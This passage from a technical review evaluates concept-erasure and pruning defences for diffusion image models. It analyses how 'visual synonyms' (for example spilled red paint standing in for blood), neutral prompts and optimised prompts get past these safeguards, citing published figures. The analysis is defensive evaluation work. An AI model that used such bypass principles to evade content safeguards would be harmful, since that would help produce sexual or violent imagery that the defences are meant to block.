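$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

UCE needs a list of concepts to preserve. Diff-QuickFix instead keeps the matrix close to its old value in every direction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In the earlier UCE example, the old matrix was the identity, the anchor was $(1,0)$ and its new output was $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=1$, Diff-QuickFix moves the anchor's output halfway, to $(0.5,0.5)$, and with $\lambda=0.1$ to about $(0.09,0.91)$. The output for $(0,1)$ stays the same in both cases.

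The edit takes less than a second, and its CLIP scores were comparable to those of methods that retrain the U-Net. When Basu and colleagues made the same edit in any of the other 11 blocks, the concept stayed, which is good evidence that the tracing had found the right place in this encoder. But they used the edit only to remove styles and objects and to update facts, and didn't test it on unsafe content. In Lee and colleagues' preliminary test, an edit to one matrix in the first block removed most but not all nudity.

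The map also applies only to one family of models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing works for early versions of Stable Diffusion but generalises less well to newer models such as SD-XL and DeepFloyd. A developer who changes the model has to repeat the search, perhaps with a different method.

### SalUn: scoring weights on the unwanted pictures alone

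Causal tracing needs a full generation for every layer it tests, which would be hopeless for millions of individual weights. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) start from a forgetting set, a collection of pictures and captions that show the unwanted concept. They compute the ordinary training loss $\ell_f$ on this set and mark the weights to which it is most sensitive:

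$$m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\left|\partial\ell_f/\partial\theta_i\right|\ge\gamma\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is the median, so SalUn normally marks half of the weights, whatever the concept. It then retrains the marked weights instead of setting them to zero. The retraining makes the noise prediction for the unwanted concept match the prediction for a different concept, while a second loss term preserves the model's performance on other images.

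SalUn computes the score from the forgetting set alone, without using harmless pictures for comparison. If that set shows naked people, a weight that matters for every picture of a person will score high, and SalUn will mark it. During retraining, the second loss term then has to preserve the model's ability to draw clothed people.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the marking helps by replacing it with a random selection of weights. On a small model that had to forget aeroplanes, random selection gave noisy pictures and damaged other classes. In tests on Stable Diffusion with ten kinds of object, a classifier failed to recognise the erased object in 99.8% of SalUn's pictures and 99.4% of ESD's. On I2P prompts, fewer naked body parts were detected in SalUn's pictures than in ESD's. These results support concentrating the retraining on sensitive weights, but SalUn hardly localises a concept,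 since it marks half the network.

### ConceptPrune: comparing paired prompts

Comparing prompts with and without a concept allows a much narrower search. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a photo of a person with and without the word "naked", or a cat with and without "in the style of Van Gogh". It looks for the concept in the feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately after the attention layers have exchanged information between positions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 feed-forward layers.

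For the second weight matrix of such a layer, the score combines the size of a weight with the size of its input:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all prompts and image positions. Chavhan and colleagues took the formula from a method that shrinks language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. They delete high scorers instead. A weight has to meet two conditions:

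- With the concept prompts, its score is in the top 1% of its row for nudity, or the top 2% for styles and objects.
- Its score with the concept prompts is higher than with the matching prompts.

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an input of size 4 with the concept and 2.4 without it. Its scores are 2.0 and 1.2, so it meets the second condition, and ConceptPrune sets it to zero if 2.0 is also high enough for its row. The second condition is met however small the increase, so a weight with scores of 2.00 and 1.99 would also be set to zero, although the model uses it almost as much for the harmless prompts.

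The search covers only the first 9 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the method permanently deletes any weight that qualifies at even one of them. Chavhan and colleagues found this enough to remove a concept while keeping the object it was attached to. However, the search misses weights that matter only late in the process.

The deleted weights make up about 0.12% of the model. With these weights removed, 47 I2P prompts still produced nudity, compared with 796 for the original model. After an object was deleted, a classifier recognised it in 1.8% of the pictures that should have shown it, and recognised other objects 80.4% of the time. A rival group later tested the method on the same ten objects and got worse averages, about 13% and 66%. That group used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had to guess one setting that the original paper leaves out, so some of the gap may come from the reproduction.

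### CAD: estimating what each weight contributes

The rival group was Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*. Their framework is CAD, short for Component Attribution for Diffusion Model, and it scores the influence of single weights. It first needs a number that says how strongly the model responds to a concept $c$:

$$J(c,w)=\mathbb E\big[\lVert\epsilon_w(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_w(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\big]$$

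$J$ is the squared difference between the noise predictions with an empty prompt and with the anchor, for the same noisy picture $x_t$. The model itself generates the pictures from the anchor. If the anchor has no effect on the prediction, $J$ is zero.

The score of weight $w_i$ is

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

The derivative is the rate at which $J$ changes with the weight, so multiplying it by the weight estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. For a weight of 0.2 and a derivative of 3, deleting the weight should lower $J$ by about 0.6. CAD holds the empty-prompt prediction fixed during this calculation. The CAD-Erase method then sets the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights to zero for an object, or 0.075% for nudity. The anchor for nudity is the word "naked".

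Nguyen and colleagues checked the estimate by deleting small random groups of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the actual ones. Random groups are an easy test, though. CAD-Erase deletes all the strongest weights together, and the estimate assumes their effects add up. If either of two weights is enough to draw something, deleting one changes little, so both can get a low score.

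Nguyen and colleagues used NudeNet to count body parts in images generated from I2P prompts. More than half of the detections in the original model's images were armpits, bellies, feet and male chests, so the right-hand column below leaves these out. RECE continues training from UCE's edit.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All body parts detected | Female breasts, buttocks and genitals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 798 | 344 |
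| UCE | 229 | 85 |
| RECE | 98 | 34 |
| ESD | 88 | 51 |
| ConceptPrune | 62 | 23 |
| CAD-Erase | 43 | 28 |

CAD-Erase has the lowest total, but ConceptPrune does slightly better on the more explicit body parts. Both pruning methods do better than the editing methods on both measures. CAD-Erase has a CLIP score of 31.30 on everyday captions, compared with 31.32 for the original model.

The advantage doesn't carry over fully to other models. CAD-Erase lowered the total by 95% on version 1.4, 87% on SD-XL, 69% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and only 64% on version 2.1. RECE removed almost everything on version 2.1, but its CLIP score was lower.

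Nguyen and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that knowledge of a concept sits in a small number of weights, whose removal stops the model from generating the concept. On two fixed collections of adversarial prompts, CAD-Erase cut nudity detections by 97% and 99%. But when an optimiser with access to the pruned model searched for prompts that bring nudity back, it succeeded in 68% to 69% of cases, and in 76% to 78% for ConceptPrune. A small number of weights seems to carry most of the model's normal response to the word "naked", but much of what the model needs for drawing nudity must remain elsewhere.

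CAD also identified weights that suppress a concept. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores for cassette players, the share of recognisable cassette players rose from 7.2% to 27.6%. A weight that suppresses one concept may help to generate another, so deleting it to remove the second concept could in principle strengthen the first. The paper doesn't measure how often that happens.

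### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods run into the same difficulty, that a single neuron or weight often serves several unrelated purposes. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the purposes before anyone decides what to disable. It is a small extra network that takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rewrites it as a sum of features:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z=\sum_i z_i f_i$$

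The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the bias $b$ produce a list of feature strengths $z$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature has a fixed direction $f_i$, and the decoder adds the directions in proportion to their strengths. The list normally has far more entries than $x$, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given input. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

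where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second either keeps the list sparse or prevents features from never being used. With few features available for each input, the network does best if every feature stands for something that recurs in the data, such as a colour or a kind of object.

Suppose one feature with direction $(1,0)$ responds to people and another with direction $(0,1)$ responds to nudity. The vector $(3,2)$ then contains the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 2. Setting the second strength to zero and decoding gives $(3,0)$, which removes the nudity component and keeps the person component. If one neuron responded to both, setting it to zero would affect both.

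Nan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, place the autoencoder inside the text encoder. They describe each concept as a combination of features and suspect that editing damages harmless concepts because these combinations overlap. Their method, Interpret-then-Deactivate, therefore switches off only the features that the target doesn't share with normal concepts. The method also uses these features to detect whether a prompt contains the target, so it can leave other prompts alone. They report that it removes celebrities, artistic styles and explicit content without interfering with normal concepts.

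The argument for erasing a concept only from the text embedding is that the embedding largely determines what the picture means. This is reasonable for prompts that describe the concept. But a prompt for spilled red paint, which can produce a picture that looks like blood, may activate no feature for blood. The method would then have nothing to erase, a weakness it shares with other defences in the text encoder.

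SAeUron, another method from 2025, trains its autoencoder on activations inside the denoiser. It compares how strongly each feature responds when the model generates the target concept and when it generates other things, then suppresses the features that respond mainly to the target. Working inside the denoiser is more promising for implicit prompts because the activations there reflect the forming image as well as the prompt. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it might have a feature for dark red spatter even if nobody specified one. But SAeUron would suppress that feature only if it responded mainly to the target, and the builder chooses which concepts to compare.

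### The two errors of localisation

Three invented neurons show how such a choice can go wrong. A builder wants to remove blood and measures each neuron's average activity on prompts that mention blood and on matching prompts that don't. A neuron's score is the difference between the two averages, and the cut-off is 0.5. The last two columns are for prompts the builder never tries.

| Neuron | Blood named | Blood absent | Score | Spilled red paint | Ketchup |
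|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose a picture looks like blood when the three activities add up to at least 1.5. Before pruning, the prompts that name blood reach 1.8 and the paint prompt reaches 1.7. Only neuron A scores above the cut-off, so only neuron A is pruned. The prompts that name blood then fall to 0.9, and the builder's test appears to succeed. The paint prompt falls only to 1.6, which is still enough to look like blood, because it depends on neuron C, whose activity was not unusual on any test prompt.

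The first error is to miss a component that the chosen prompts don't activate. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 also disables neuron B, and the paint prompt drops to 0.9. But most of the activity for ketchup comes from neuron B, so the model can no longer draw ketchup properly. This is the second error, disabling a component that the model also uses for harmless pictures. No positive cut-off disables neuron C. The builder could raise its score by adding paint prompts to the first group, but only after thinking of those prompts.

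The published experiments include several examples of the second error. When Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to remove the English Springer, a breed of spaniel, a few related breeds disappeared too. When they used it to switch the gender of people in pictures, it sometimes removed the person altogether. CAD-Erase lowered recognition of the ten erased objects from 78.2% to 1.8%, but it also lowered recognition of the other objects from 78.2% to 71.2%, while UCE left it at about 79%. Removing Rembrandt's style could also affect Caravaggio's.

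The damage depends a lot on where the builder looks. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the object test in other parts of the U-Net:

| Where CAD-Erase deleted weights | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

When the method was applied to cross-attention, the model still drew a quarter of the erased objects and lost nearly half of its ability to draw the rest. The feed-forward layers separate objects much better. As Nguyen and colleagues deleted more weights there, the erased object almost vanished before the others began to suffer noticeably. This result supports pruning, but golf balls and churches look much less alike than blood and ketchup, which may be harder to separate.

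Evidence for the first error is harder to find in these papers because they mostly test prompts that name or describe the removed concept. The optimised prompts show that the model can still produce the concept in other ways, but they are very different from an ordinary sentence about paint. Huang and colleagues object that pruning misses visual synonyms, and they also expect stronger pruning to damage shared visual features, as in the ketchup column above. A later section compares the measured rates.

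A builder can reduce both errors by choosing the two groups of prompts well. The concept prompts determine which routes the search can find, and the matching prompts determine which shared components it spares. Comparing a bloody bandage with a clean one gives a high score to every component that draws red liquid. If the second group also contains bandages stained with ketchup, those components respond to both groups and their scores fall. The components still above the cut-off are the ones the model uses to distinguish blood from ketchup, and if the two pictures look the same, they may reflect little more than the word "blood" in the prompt.

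## Does the weakness follow? The argument premise by premise

Huang and colleagues make the same objection to filters, edited models and pruned models, which is that a prompt for spilled red paint can get past all of them. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders make each defence from an exposed concept.
2. The effect of the defence fades as prompts get further from its anchor.
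3. Some prompts lie far from the anchor in text and still yield the same picture.
4. The defence therefore misses those prompts.

The first premise holds for nearly every defence described so far, but it concerns how builders make a defence, not how far the defence reaches. The conclusion depends on how quickly the effect fades with distance from the anchor and how far from the anchor the troublesome prompts are. Suppose an edit weakens the blood in a picture in proportion to the prompt's similarity to the anchor, and viewers stop seeing blood once it is weakened by 30%. The edit then works on a prompt with a similarity of 0.5 and fails on one with a similarity of 0.2. The second premise does not apply to checkers for finished pictures, because they do not use the prompt.

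### Two conditions for a visual synonym

AEGIS defines a visual synonym by comparing it with two other prompts. In the paint example, the synonym $c_{\text{syn}}$ is "spilled red paint", the explicit prompt $c_{\text{exp}}$ asks for blood, and the harmless control $c_{\text{ben}}$ is "spilled blue paint". The first condition concerns their text embeddings $E$:

$$\cos\big(E(c_{\text{syn}}),E(c_{\text{ben}})\big)-\cos\big(E(c_{\text{syn}}),E(c_{\text{exp}})\big)\ge\delta$$

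Here $\delta$ is any positive number. Suppose the red paint prompt has a similarity of 0.90 with blue paint and 0.40 with the request for blood. The difference is 0.50, so the prompt meets the condition for $\delta=0.3$. A second openly bloody prompt might have similarities of 0.35 and 0.85, respectively. Its difference is −0.50, so it does not meet the condition.

This condition is weaker than the third premise. Similarities of 0.95 and 0.60 would meet it, because a difference of 0.35 is large enough, but a defence anchored on "blood" may easily cover a prompt whose similarity to a request for blood is 0.60. Huang and colleagues describe visual synonyms as "semantically orthogonal" to prohibited concepts, which would need a second similarity close to 0, but the formula doesn't require that. The condition is also easier to meet when the control is worded almost exactly like the synonym, because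 this pushes the first similarity towards 1.

The second condition requires the synonym's picture to move away from the picture of blue paint and towards the one that the explicit prompt gives. Huang and colleagues state this only in words, and their tests use a detector to decide whether a picture is unsafe. By that test, many of their violence prompts aren't reliable visual synonyms. Plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave a flagged picture for 65% of the 121 prompts, so about 42 failed to produce one. The 89 nudity prompts produced flagged pictures 98% of the time on version 1.4 but only 54% of the time on version 2.1, so a prompt can be a visual synonym for one model and not for another.

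### How far an anchor's effect spreads

Chen and colleagues ran a small test that bears directly on the second premise. They used negative prompting to steer Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from one keyword at a time, then counted how many unsafe pictures disappeared for prompts about that keyword and about related ones. These are the shares removed for four of their five violence keywords:

| Subject of the prompts | Steering away from "violence" | From "corpse" | From "weapons" | From "blood" |
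|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100% | 20% | 13% | 33% |
| Fights | 74% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Corpses | 89% | 95% | 63% | 74% |
| Weapons | 70% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Blood | 39% | 22% | 17% | 56% |

Steering away from "blood" did work less well on prompts about other subjects. It removed over half of the unsafe pictures from prompts about blood, a tenth from prompts about weapons and none from prompts about fights.

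But similarity of meaning can't be the whole explanation. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, yet steering away from "weapons" removed 63% of the unsafe pictures for corpses, while steering away from "corpse" removed only 5% of those for weapons. Unsafe pictures may be easier to remove for some subjects than for others. The exact word also isn't always the best one to steer away from. For prompts about fights, "violence" removed 74% of the unsafe pictures and "fight" only 42%. Judging from the fractions, each percentage is based on about 20 pictures or fewer, so only the large differences mean much.

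An editing method called SPM makes the second premise true by design. During generation it computes how far the prompt is from the anchor in meaning, and it acts less on distant prompts to protect harmless ones. It removed only 5.5% of the unsafe pictures across four collections of risky prompts, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this computation. However, ESD-u has no such computation, and it removed just 5.4% in the same test, in which it had to erase 14 keywords for nudity, violence and horror together. With the nudity keywords alone, it removed 64% of the nudity on I2P. A low removal rate can therefore result from badly matched settings as well as from a defence that doesn't reach far enough.

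In AEGIS, Huang and colleagues also tested defences against Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts whose embeddings keep the unsafe meaning. If distance from the anchor were decisive, defences should handle these prompts better than visual synonyms. In the nudity test, 11 of the 17 defence settings handled them worse. SAFREE lowered the unsafe-image rate by 18% on the adversarial prompts and by 55% on the visual synonyms. ESD had no effect on the adversarial prompts and lowered the rate by 18% on the visual synonyms. The adversarial prompts may express nudity unusually strongly, which would make them hard to defend against at any distance. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a defence's reach depends on distance alone.

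### Harmless words and unsafe pictures

Older support for the third premise comes from I2P, the set of risky prompts that most of these papers use. Schramowski and colleagues published it with Safe Latent Diffusion. They chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each one, they searched Lexica, a site that stores pictures with the prompts that produced them, and kept the prompts of the top 250 pictures. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts.

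Lexica's search compares the query with the pictures, not with the prompts, so the method selects prompts whose pictures resemble an unsafe concept, whatever their wording. This is close to what the third premise describes. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Schramowski and colleagues then generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their two detectors flagged 39% of the pictures. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

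Prompts varied widely around the average. Among 25 randomly selected prompts, the worst would be expected to produce flagged pictures 96% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues found that unsafe pictures correlated only weakly with a prompt's toxicity and had no apparent connection to frequent words.

Chen and colleagues, whose most toxic collection gave the fewest unsafe pictures, also compared prompts by toxicity score. Prompts scoring below 0.2 gave unsafe pictures 53% of the time, compared with 44% for those between 0.2 and 0.5 and 26% for those above 0.5.

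But a prompt's toxicity score is a poor measure of its distance from an anchor. Nearly half of the Template prompts scored below 0.2 despite their explicit phrases, and a neutral description of a corpse can be very close to the anchor "corpse".

In a more relevant experiment, Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion short, neutral prompts about people from 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each. A detector found exposed genitalia in 35% of the pictures on average and in over 75% of those for Japan. The training data explains much of this. Among the 100 training pictures closest to the Japanese version of the prompt, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. The model had learned to connect an ordinary description with nudity because the two often appear together on the internet.

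The same experiment also counts against the conclusion. Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting lowered the rate for Japan from over 75% to 12.0% and the average from 35% to 9.25%. It relies on a fixed list of unsafe terms, none of which appeared in the prompts. This may have worked because prompts about people's bodies are closer to "nudity" than red paint is to "blood". If so, avoiding unsafe words isn't enough to defeat a defence.

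### Explicit and less explicit prompts

Chen and colleagues' evaluation of 13 settings of existing methods is the best independent test of whether defences do worse on less explicit prompts. They didn't label prompts as explicit or implicit, so the comparison relies on what each collection contains. Template consists of explicit phrases inserted into a fixed sentence, and I2P consists of real users' prompts, most of them mildly worded. The table gives the share of unsafe pictures that each defence removed, with separate versions of each defence for nudity and violence.

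| Unsafe pictures removed | Nudity, I2P | Nudity, Template | Violence, I2P | Violence, Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 83% | 73% | 95% | 93% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 91% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 67% | 94% | 96% |
| SalUn | 81% | 86% | 76% | 88% |
| UCE | 65% | 81% | 65% | 85% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 81% | 18% | 44% |
| ESD-x | 42% | 53% | 40% | 72% |
| MACE | 65% | 82% | 57% | 97% |

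Most of the methods that change weights fit the argument. Seven of the nine did better on explicit prompts for nudity, and seven did better on explicit prompts for violence. The gap reached 40 percentage points for MACE on violence. AdvUnlearn, which trains against changed prompts, had almost no gap.

Negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion had no such disadvantage on I2P. Both compute their correction from the partly formed image at every step, so they can respond to what is appearing in it as well as to the prompt. This is a plausible reason for the difference, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

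The evidence is limited because Template has only 30 prompts, all with the same sentence pattern, so a defence could do well on it for reasons unrelated to explicitness. The loss of effect was also only partial. UCE still removed about two thirds of the unsafe pictures from I2P prompts, so "blind spot" would be too strong a term for its weakness there.

Results for horror suggest that some concepts are hard to erase whether or not the prompt describes them directly. With UCE, the number of horror pictures fell by 5% on I2P and rose by 8% on Template. Chen and colleagues point out that horror depends on mood and atmosphere, while nudity and violence usually involve concrete things such as body parts or blood.

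### Fifteen defences against visual synonyms

Among these studies, only Huang and colleagues test the conclusion directly. They compared AEGIS with 16 existing defences. For nudity they dropped SalUn because it had damaged the model's ordinary pictures too badly, which left 15. One of these, Safe Latent Diffusion, appears in three strengths.

On visual synonyms for nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an unsafe-image rate of 0.98 without a defence, 0.80 with ESD, 0.70 with SAeUron, 0.44 with SAFREE and 0.11 with ConceptPrune. The rates for the first three defences are weaker evidence for the argument than they may appear, because the undefended model reached only 0.45 on I2P, the explicit set in this comparison. A defence that halved the rate on both sets would have a rate of 0.49 on visual synonyms and about 0.23 on I2P, even though it worked equally well on both.

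A fairer measure is the relative reduction:

$$1-\frac{\text{rate with the defence}}{\text{rate without it}}$$

For SAFREE, this is $1-0.13/0.45=71\%$ on I2P and $1-0.44/0.98=55\%$ on visual synonyms. The last two columns below apply the formula to the published rates.

| Nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Rate on I2P | Rate on visual synonyms | Reduction on I2P | Reduction on visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
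| No defence | 0.45 | 0.98 | | |
| SAeUron | 0.11 | 0.70 | 76% | 29% |
| SafeGuider | 0.07 | 0.37 | 84% | 62% |
| SAFREE | 0.13 | 0.44 | 71% | 55% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.03 | 0.17 | 93% | 83% |
| ConceptPrune | 0.03 | 0.11 | 93% | 89% |
| CAD | 0.04 | 0.12 | 91% | 88% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 0.24 | 0.55 | 47% | 44% |
| Receler | 0.08 | 0.20 | 82% | 80% |
| ESD | 0.39 | 0.80 | 13% | 18% |
| Safe-CLIP | 0.26 | 0.49 | 42% | 50% |
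| UCE | 0.18 | 0.30 | 60% | 69% |
| SafeGen | 0.16 | 0.24 | 64% | 76% |

If the argument is right, every defence in the table should show a clearly smaller reduction on visual synonyms than on I2P. Only SAeUron, SafeGuider, SAFREE and AdvUnlearn have a gap of more than 10 points. For ConceptPrune and CAD the gap is 3 or 4 points, which is too small to be meaningful with so few prompts. UCE, SafeGen, Safe-CLIP and ESD had a larger reduction on visual synonyms than on I2P, as did three settings that the table leaves out. Averaged over all 17 settings, the reduction was 52% on I2P and 50% on visual synonyms.

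SafeGuider and SAFREE fit the argument best. Both work on the prompt's embeddings and can act only when those embeddings contain something unsafe. SAeUron's weakness is more surprising because it works inside the denoiser, where the partly formed image should help it detect unsafe content. The features it suppresses may not be the ones that produce nudity from visual synonyms, which is the failure Huang and colleagues predicted for localisation.

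Yet ConceptPrune and CAD also localise nudity from prompts that name it, and they lost almost nothing. Apparently the weights they found help draw naked bodies whatever the wording. Huang and colleagues themselves report in AEGIS that explicit prompts and visual synonyms activate the same small group of attention heads once harmful content appears, which makes this less surprising. If the two kinds of prompt share components, a search that uses explicit prompts has a fair chance of finding them.

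SafeGen's result is easy to explain. Its builders retrained self-attention layers on pairs of explicit and censored pictures, so its anchors are pictures and the wording of a prompt should hardly matter. UCE's result is harder to explain because UCE changes how particular words enter the denoiser. The edited model may have drawn fewer recognisable bodies in general, since its FID on everyday captions rose from 68.58 to 110.35. But FMN raised the FID just as much and barely lowered the rate on visual synonyms, so general damage isn't enough to explain UCE's result.

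ESD's rate of 0.80 is weak evidence for the argument, since ESD hardly worked on I2P either, with a reduction of only 13%. Other groups measured much larger reductions. Chen and colleagues found 64% to 72% for ESD-u, depending on the keywords, and the *Receler* paper reported an 81% drop in the number of exposed body parts. The studies used different detectors and selections of prompts, but Receler scored almost the same in AEGIS as in its own paper, which suggests that something was wrong with this version of ESD.

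Relative reductions also depend on how explicit the pictures are without the defence. A picture of someone in a slightly open shirt may need a much smaller change to pass the detector than a picture of a fully naked person. If I2P prompts produce more borderline pictures than the visual synonyms do, the same defence will achieve a larger reduction on I2P even if it acts equally strongly on both. Some of the gap for SAFREE and the others could come from this effect rather than from the distance between prompt and anchor.

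### Doubts about the prompts and the detector

The samples are large enough to separate good defences from poor ones but too small to rank those that are close together. ConceptPrune's rate of 0.11 on visual synonyms is 10 pictures out of 89, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 20%. CAD's rate is 11 out of 89, which is too close to ConceptPrune's to rank the two. SAFREE's interval is about 34% to 54%, which doesn't overlap with ConceptPrune's.

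The prompts also all come from one source, a language model that reworded openly harmful prompts, and the rest of each sentence may still suggest the original scene. This could make visual synonyms easier to defend against than a prompt about paint that somebody wrote from scratch. Without a defense, the nudity prompts produced nudity 98% of the time, which would be unlikely if they kept no trace of the original meaning.

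I2P is a doubtful choice for the explicit set. For each concept, Huang and colleagues used 300 I2P prompts that were predicted to produce inappropriate images at least 50% of the time. This filter selects for unsafe results, not explicit wording. They also describe I2P as replacing prohibited terms with close equivalents. Schramowski and colleagues made no such replacements when they built I2P, but Huang and colleagues' description still conflicts with calling the prompts explicit.

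If many I2P prompts are implicit, comparing the two sets can't show how much less effective a defence is when the wording isn't explicit. But that wouldn't support the argument, because ConceptPrune, CAD and AdvUnlearn lowered the rate on I2P by more than 90%, and they would have done so on prompts that mostly don't name the concept.

Huang and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if the nudity detector NudeNet found any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits, bellies and male chests. A defence that dresses a naked person in a swimsuit has arguably succeeded, but this measure would often count the result as a failure.

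Schramowski and colleagues observed this behaviour in Safe Latent Diffusion. Its medium setting tended to turn nudity into something like a bikini, and stronger settings added progressively more clothing. The medium setting's rate of 0.71 on visual synonyms may therefore include many pictures that most people would accept. Chen and colleagues compared how thoroughly defences removed breasts, buttocks and genitals with how thoroughly they removed feet, armpits and bellies. The medium setting reduced the first group by 12 points more than the second, so counting all nine parts makes the setting look less effective than it is.

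It is also unclear which version of CAD Huang and colleagues tested. They expand the name as "Context-Aware Decoupling" and describe a method that suppresses attention heads. But they cite Nguyen, Phan and Doan, whose method deletes individual weights and worked best in the feed-forward layers. Huang and colleagues say they used the official code, in which case only their description is wrong.

### Violence and a newer model

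On violence, the defences that should fail most clearly did best. The undefended rate on visual synonyms was 0.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Violence, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Rate on I2P | Rate on visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Safe-CLIP | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| SAFREE | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| SafeGuider | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| CAD | 0.03 | 0.12 |
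| UCE | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Receler | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| ESD | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Safe-CLIP lowered the rate by 92%, although it only retrains the text encoder. According to the argument, a visual synonym's embedding has nothing unsafe in it for such a defence to redirect. Safe-CLIP's scores on everyday captions stayed close to those of the undefended model, so it didn't lower the rate by making pictures worse in general. Most likely, the embeddings still carried some violent meaning, perhaps from the rest of the sentence, which would mean the prompts were not as far from the anchors as the third premise requires. AEGIS reached 0.00 on the same set, a difference from Safe-CLIP of about six pictures out of 121.

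The I2P violence figures are too coarse to compare relative reductions usefully. The undefended rate of 0.13 means about 39 flagged pictures out of 300, so a change of 0.01 in the defended rate moves the relative reduction by almost 8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found the classifier, MHSC, to be conservative, so it may have missed some violent pictures both with and without a defence.

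Huang and colleagues repeated the test on FLUX.1 with four existing defences. Without a defence, visual synonyms for nudity produced unsafe pictures 85% of the time. EraseAnything and DES lowered this rate by less than 6%, but they changed the rate on I2P just as little. Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the rate by 18% on visual synonyms and 7% on I2P. Only negative prompting showed the predicted gap, lowering the rate by 56% on I2P and 21% on visual synonyms. The test can't show whether a defence is especially weak against visual synonyms if it barely works on either set of prompts.

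The FLUX.1 comparison may not use the same prompts throughout. The undefended rate of 85.39% is exactly 76 out of 89, whereas the rates for the four existing defences are all whole numbers out of 67.

### Retraining on visual synonyms

If the weakness were built into a kind of defence, giving it better examples shouldn't help much. Huang and colleagues tested this because they wanted to know whether AEGIS did well merely because they had developed it with visual synonyms. They retrained three of the existing defences with such prompts and tested them again:

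| Unsafe-image rate on visual synonyms | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 79.78% | 0% |
| ESD, violence | 29.75% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn, nudity | 17.00% | 0% |
| ConceptPrune, nudity | 11.24% | 6.74% |

ESD went from one of the worst results to a rate of zero on 89 prompts. That is a very large improvement, even though the true rate could still be about 3%. It requires changing only the prompts that define what ESD should erase, not the method, the layers it edits or its loss. Missing examples therefore seem to explain much of the original failure, regardless of how much the retraining degraded harmless pictures.

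Part of the improvement may come from retraining ESD on dozens of full sentences, whether or not they contain visual synonyms. The original version also performed poorly on I2P, and the retraining may have corrected that general problem. Retraining ESD on the same number of explicit prompts would separate the two explanations.

Another entry in the published results is probably a mistake. The rate for AdvUnlearn on violence is listed as falling from 23.00% to 6.74%, but 6.74% isn't possible with 121 prompts. It is 6 out of 89. The same rate, CLIP score and FID appear for the retrained ConceptPrune on nudity, so somebody seems to have copied them into the wrong place.

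Defenders of the argument can accept all of this, because retraining ESD on visual synonyms shows it those synonyms in advance. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to list every possible synonym, since people can always write new ones. They are right, but the builder may not need a complete list, because the retrained ESD handled all of the test prompts even though they were new to it.

How well such training generalizes is uncertain. Huang and colleagues checked that none of their 60 training prompts per concept appeared in the test set, but the same language model produced both sets in the same way. Spilled paint could therefore stand in for blood in both a training prompt and a differently worded test prompt. A more demanding experiment would retrain ESD on one group's visual synonyms and test it on another's.

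## Harmless parts that make an unsafe whole

A checker that examines only the image can catch a visual synonym however the prompt is worded, because the picture still looks like something forbidden. The checker largely loses this advantage when each part of the picture is permitted and the harm comes from how the parts relate. Few services would block cars or wine bottles, but a picture of a driver holding an open bottle shows drunk driving.

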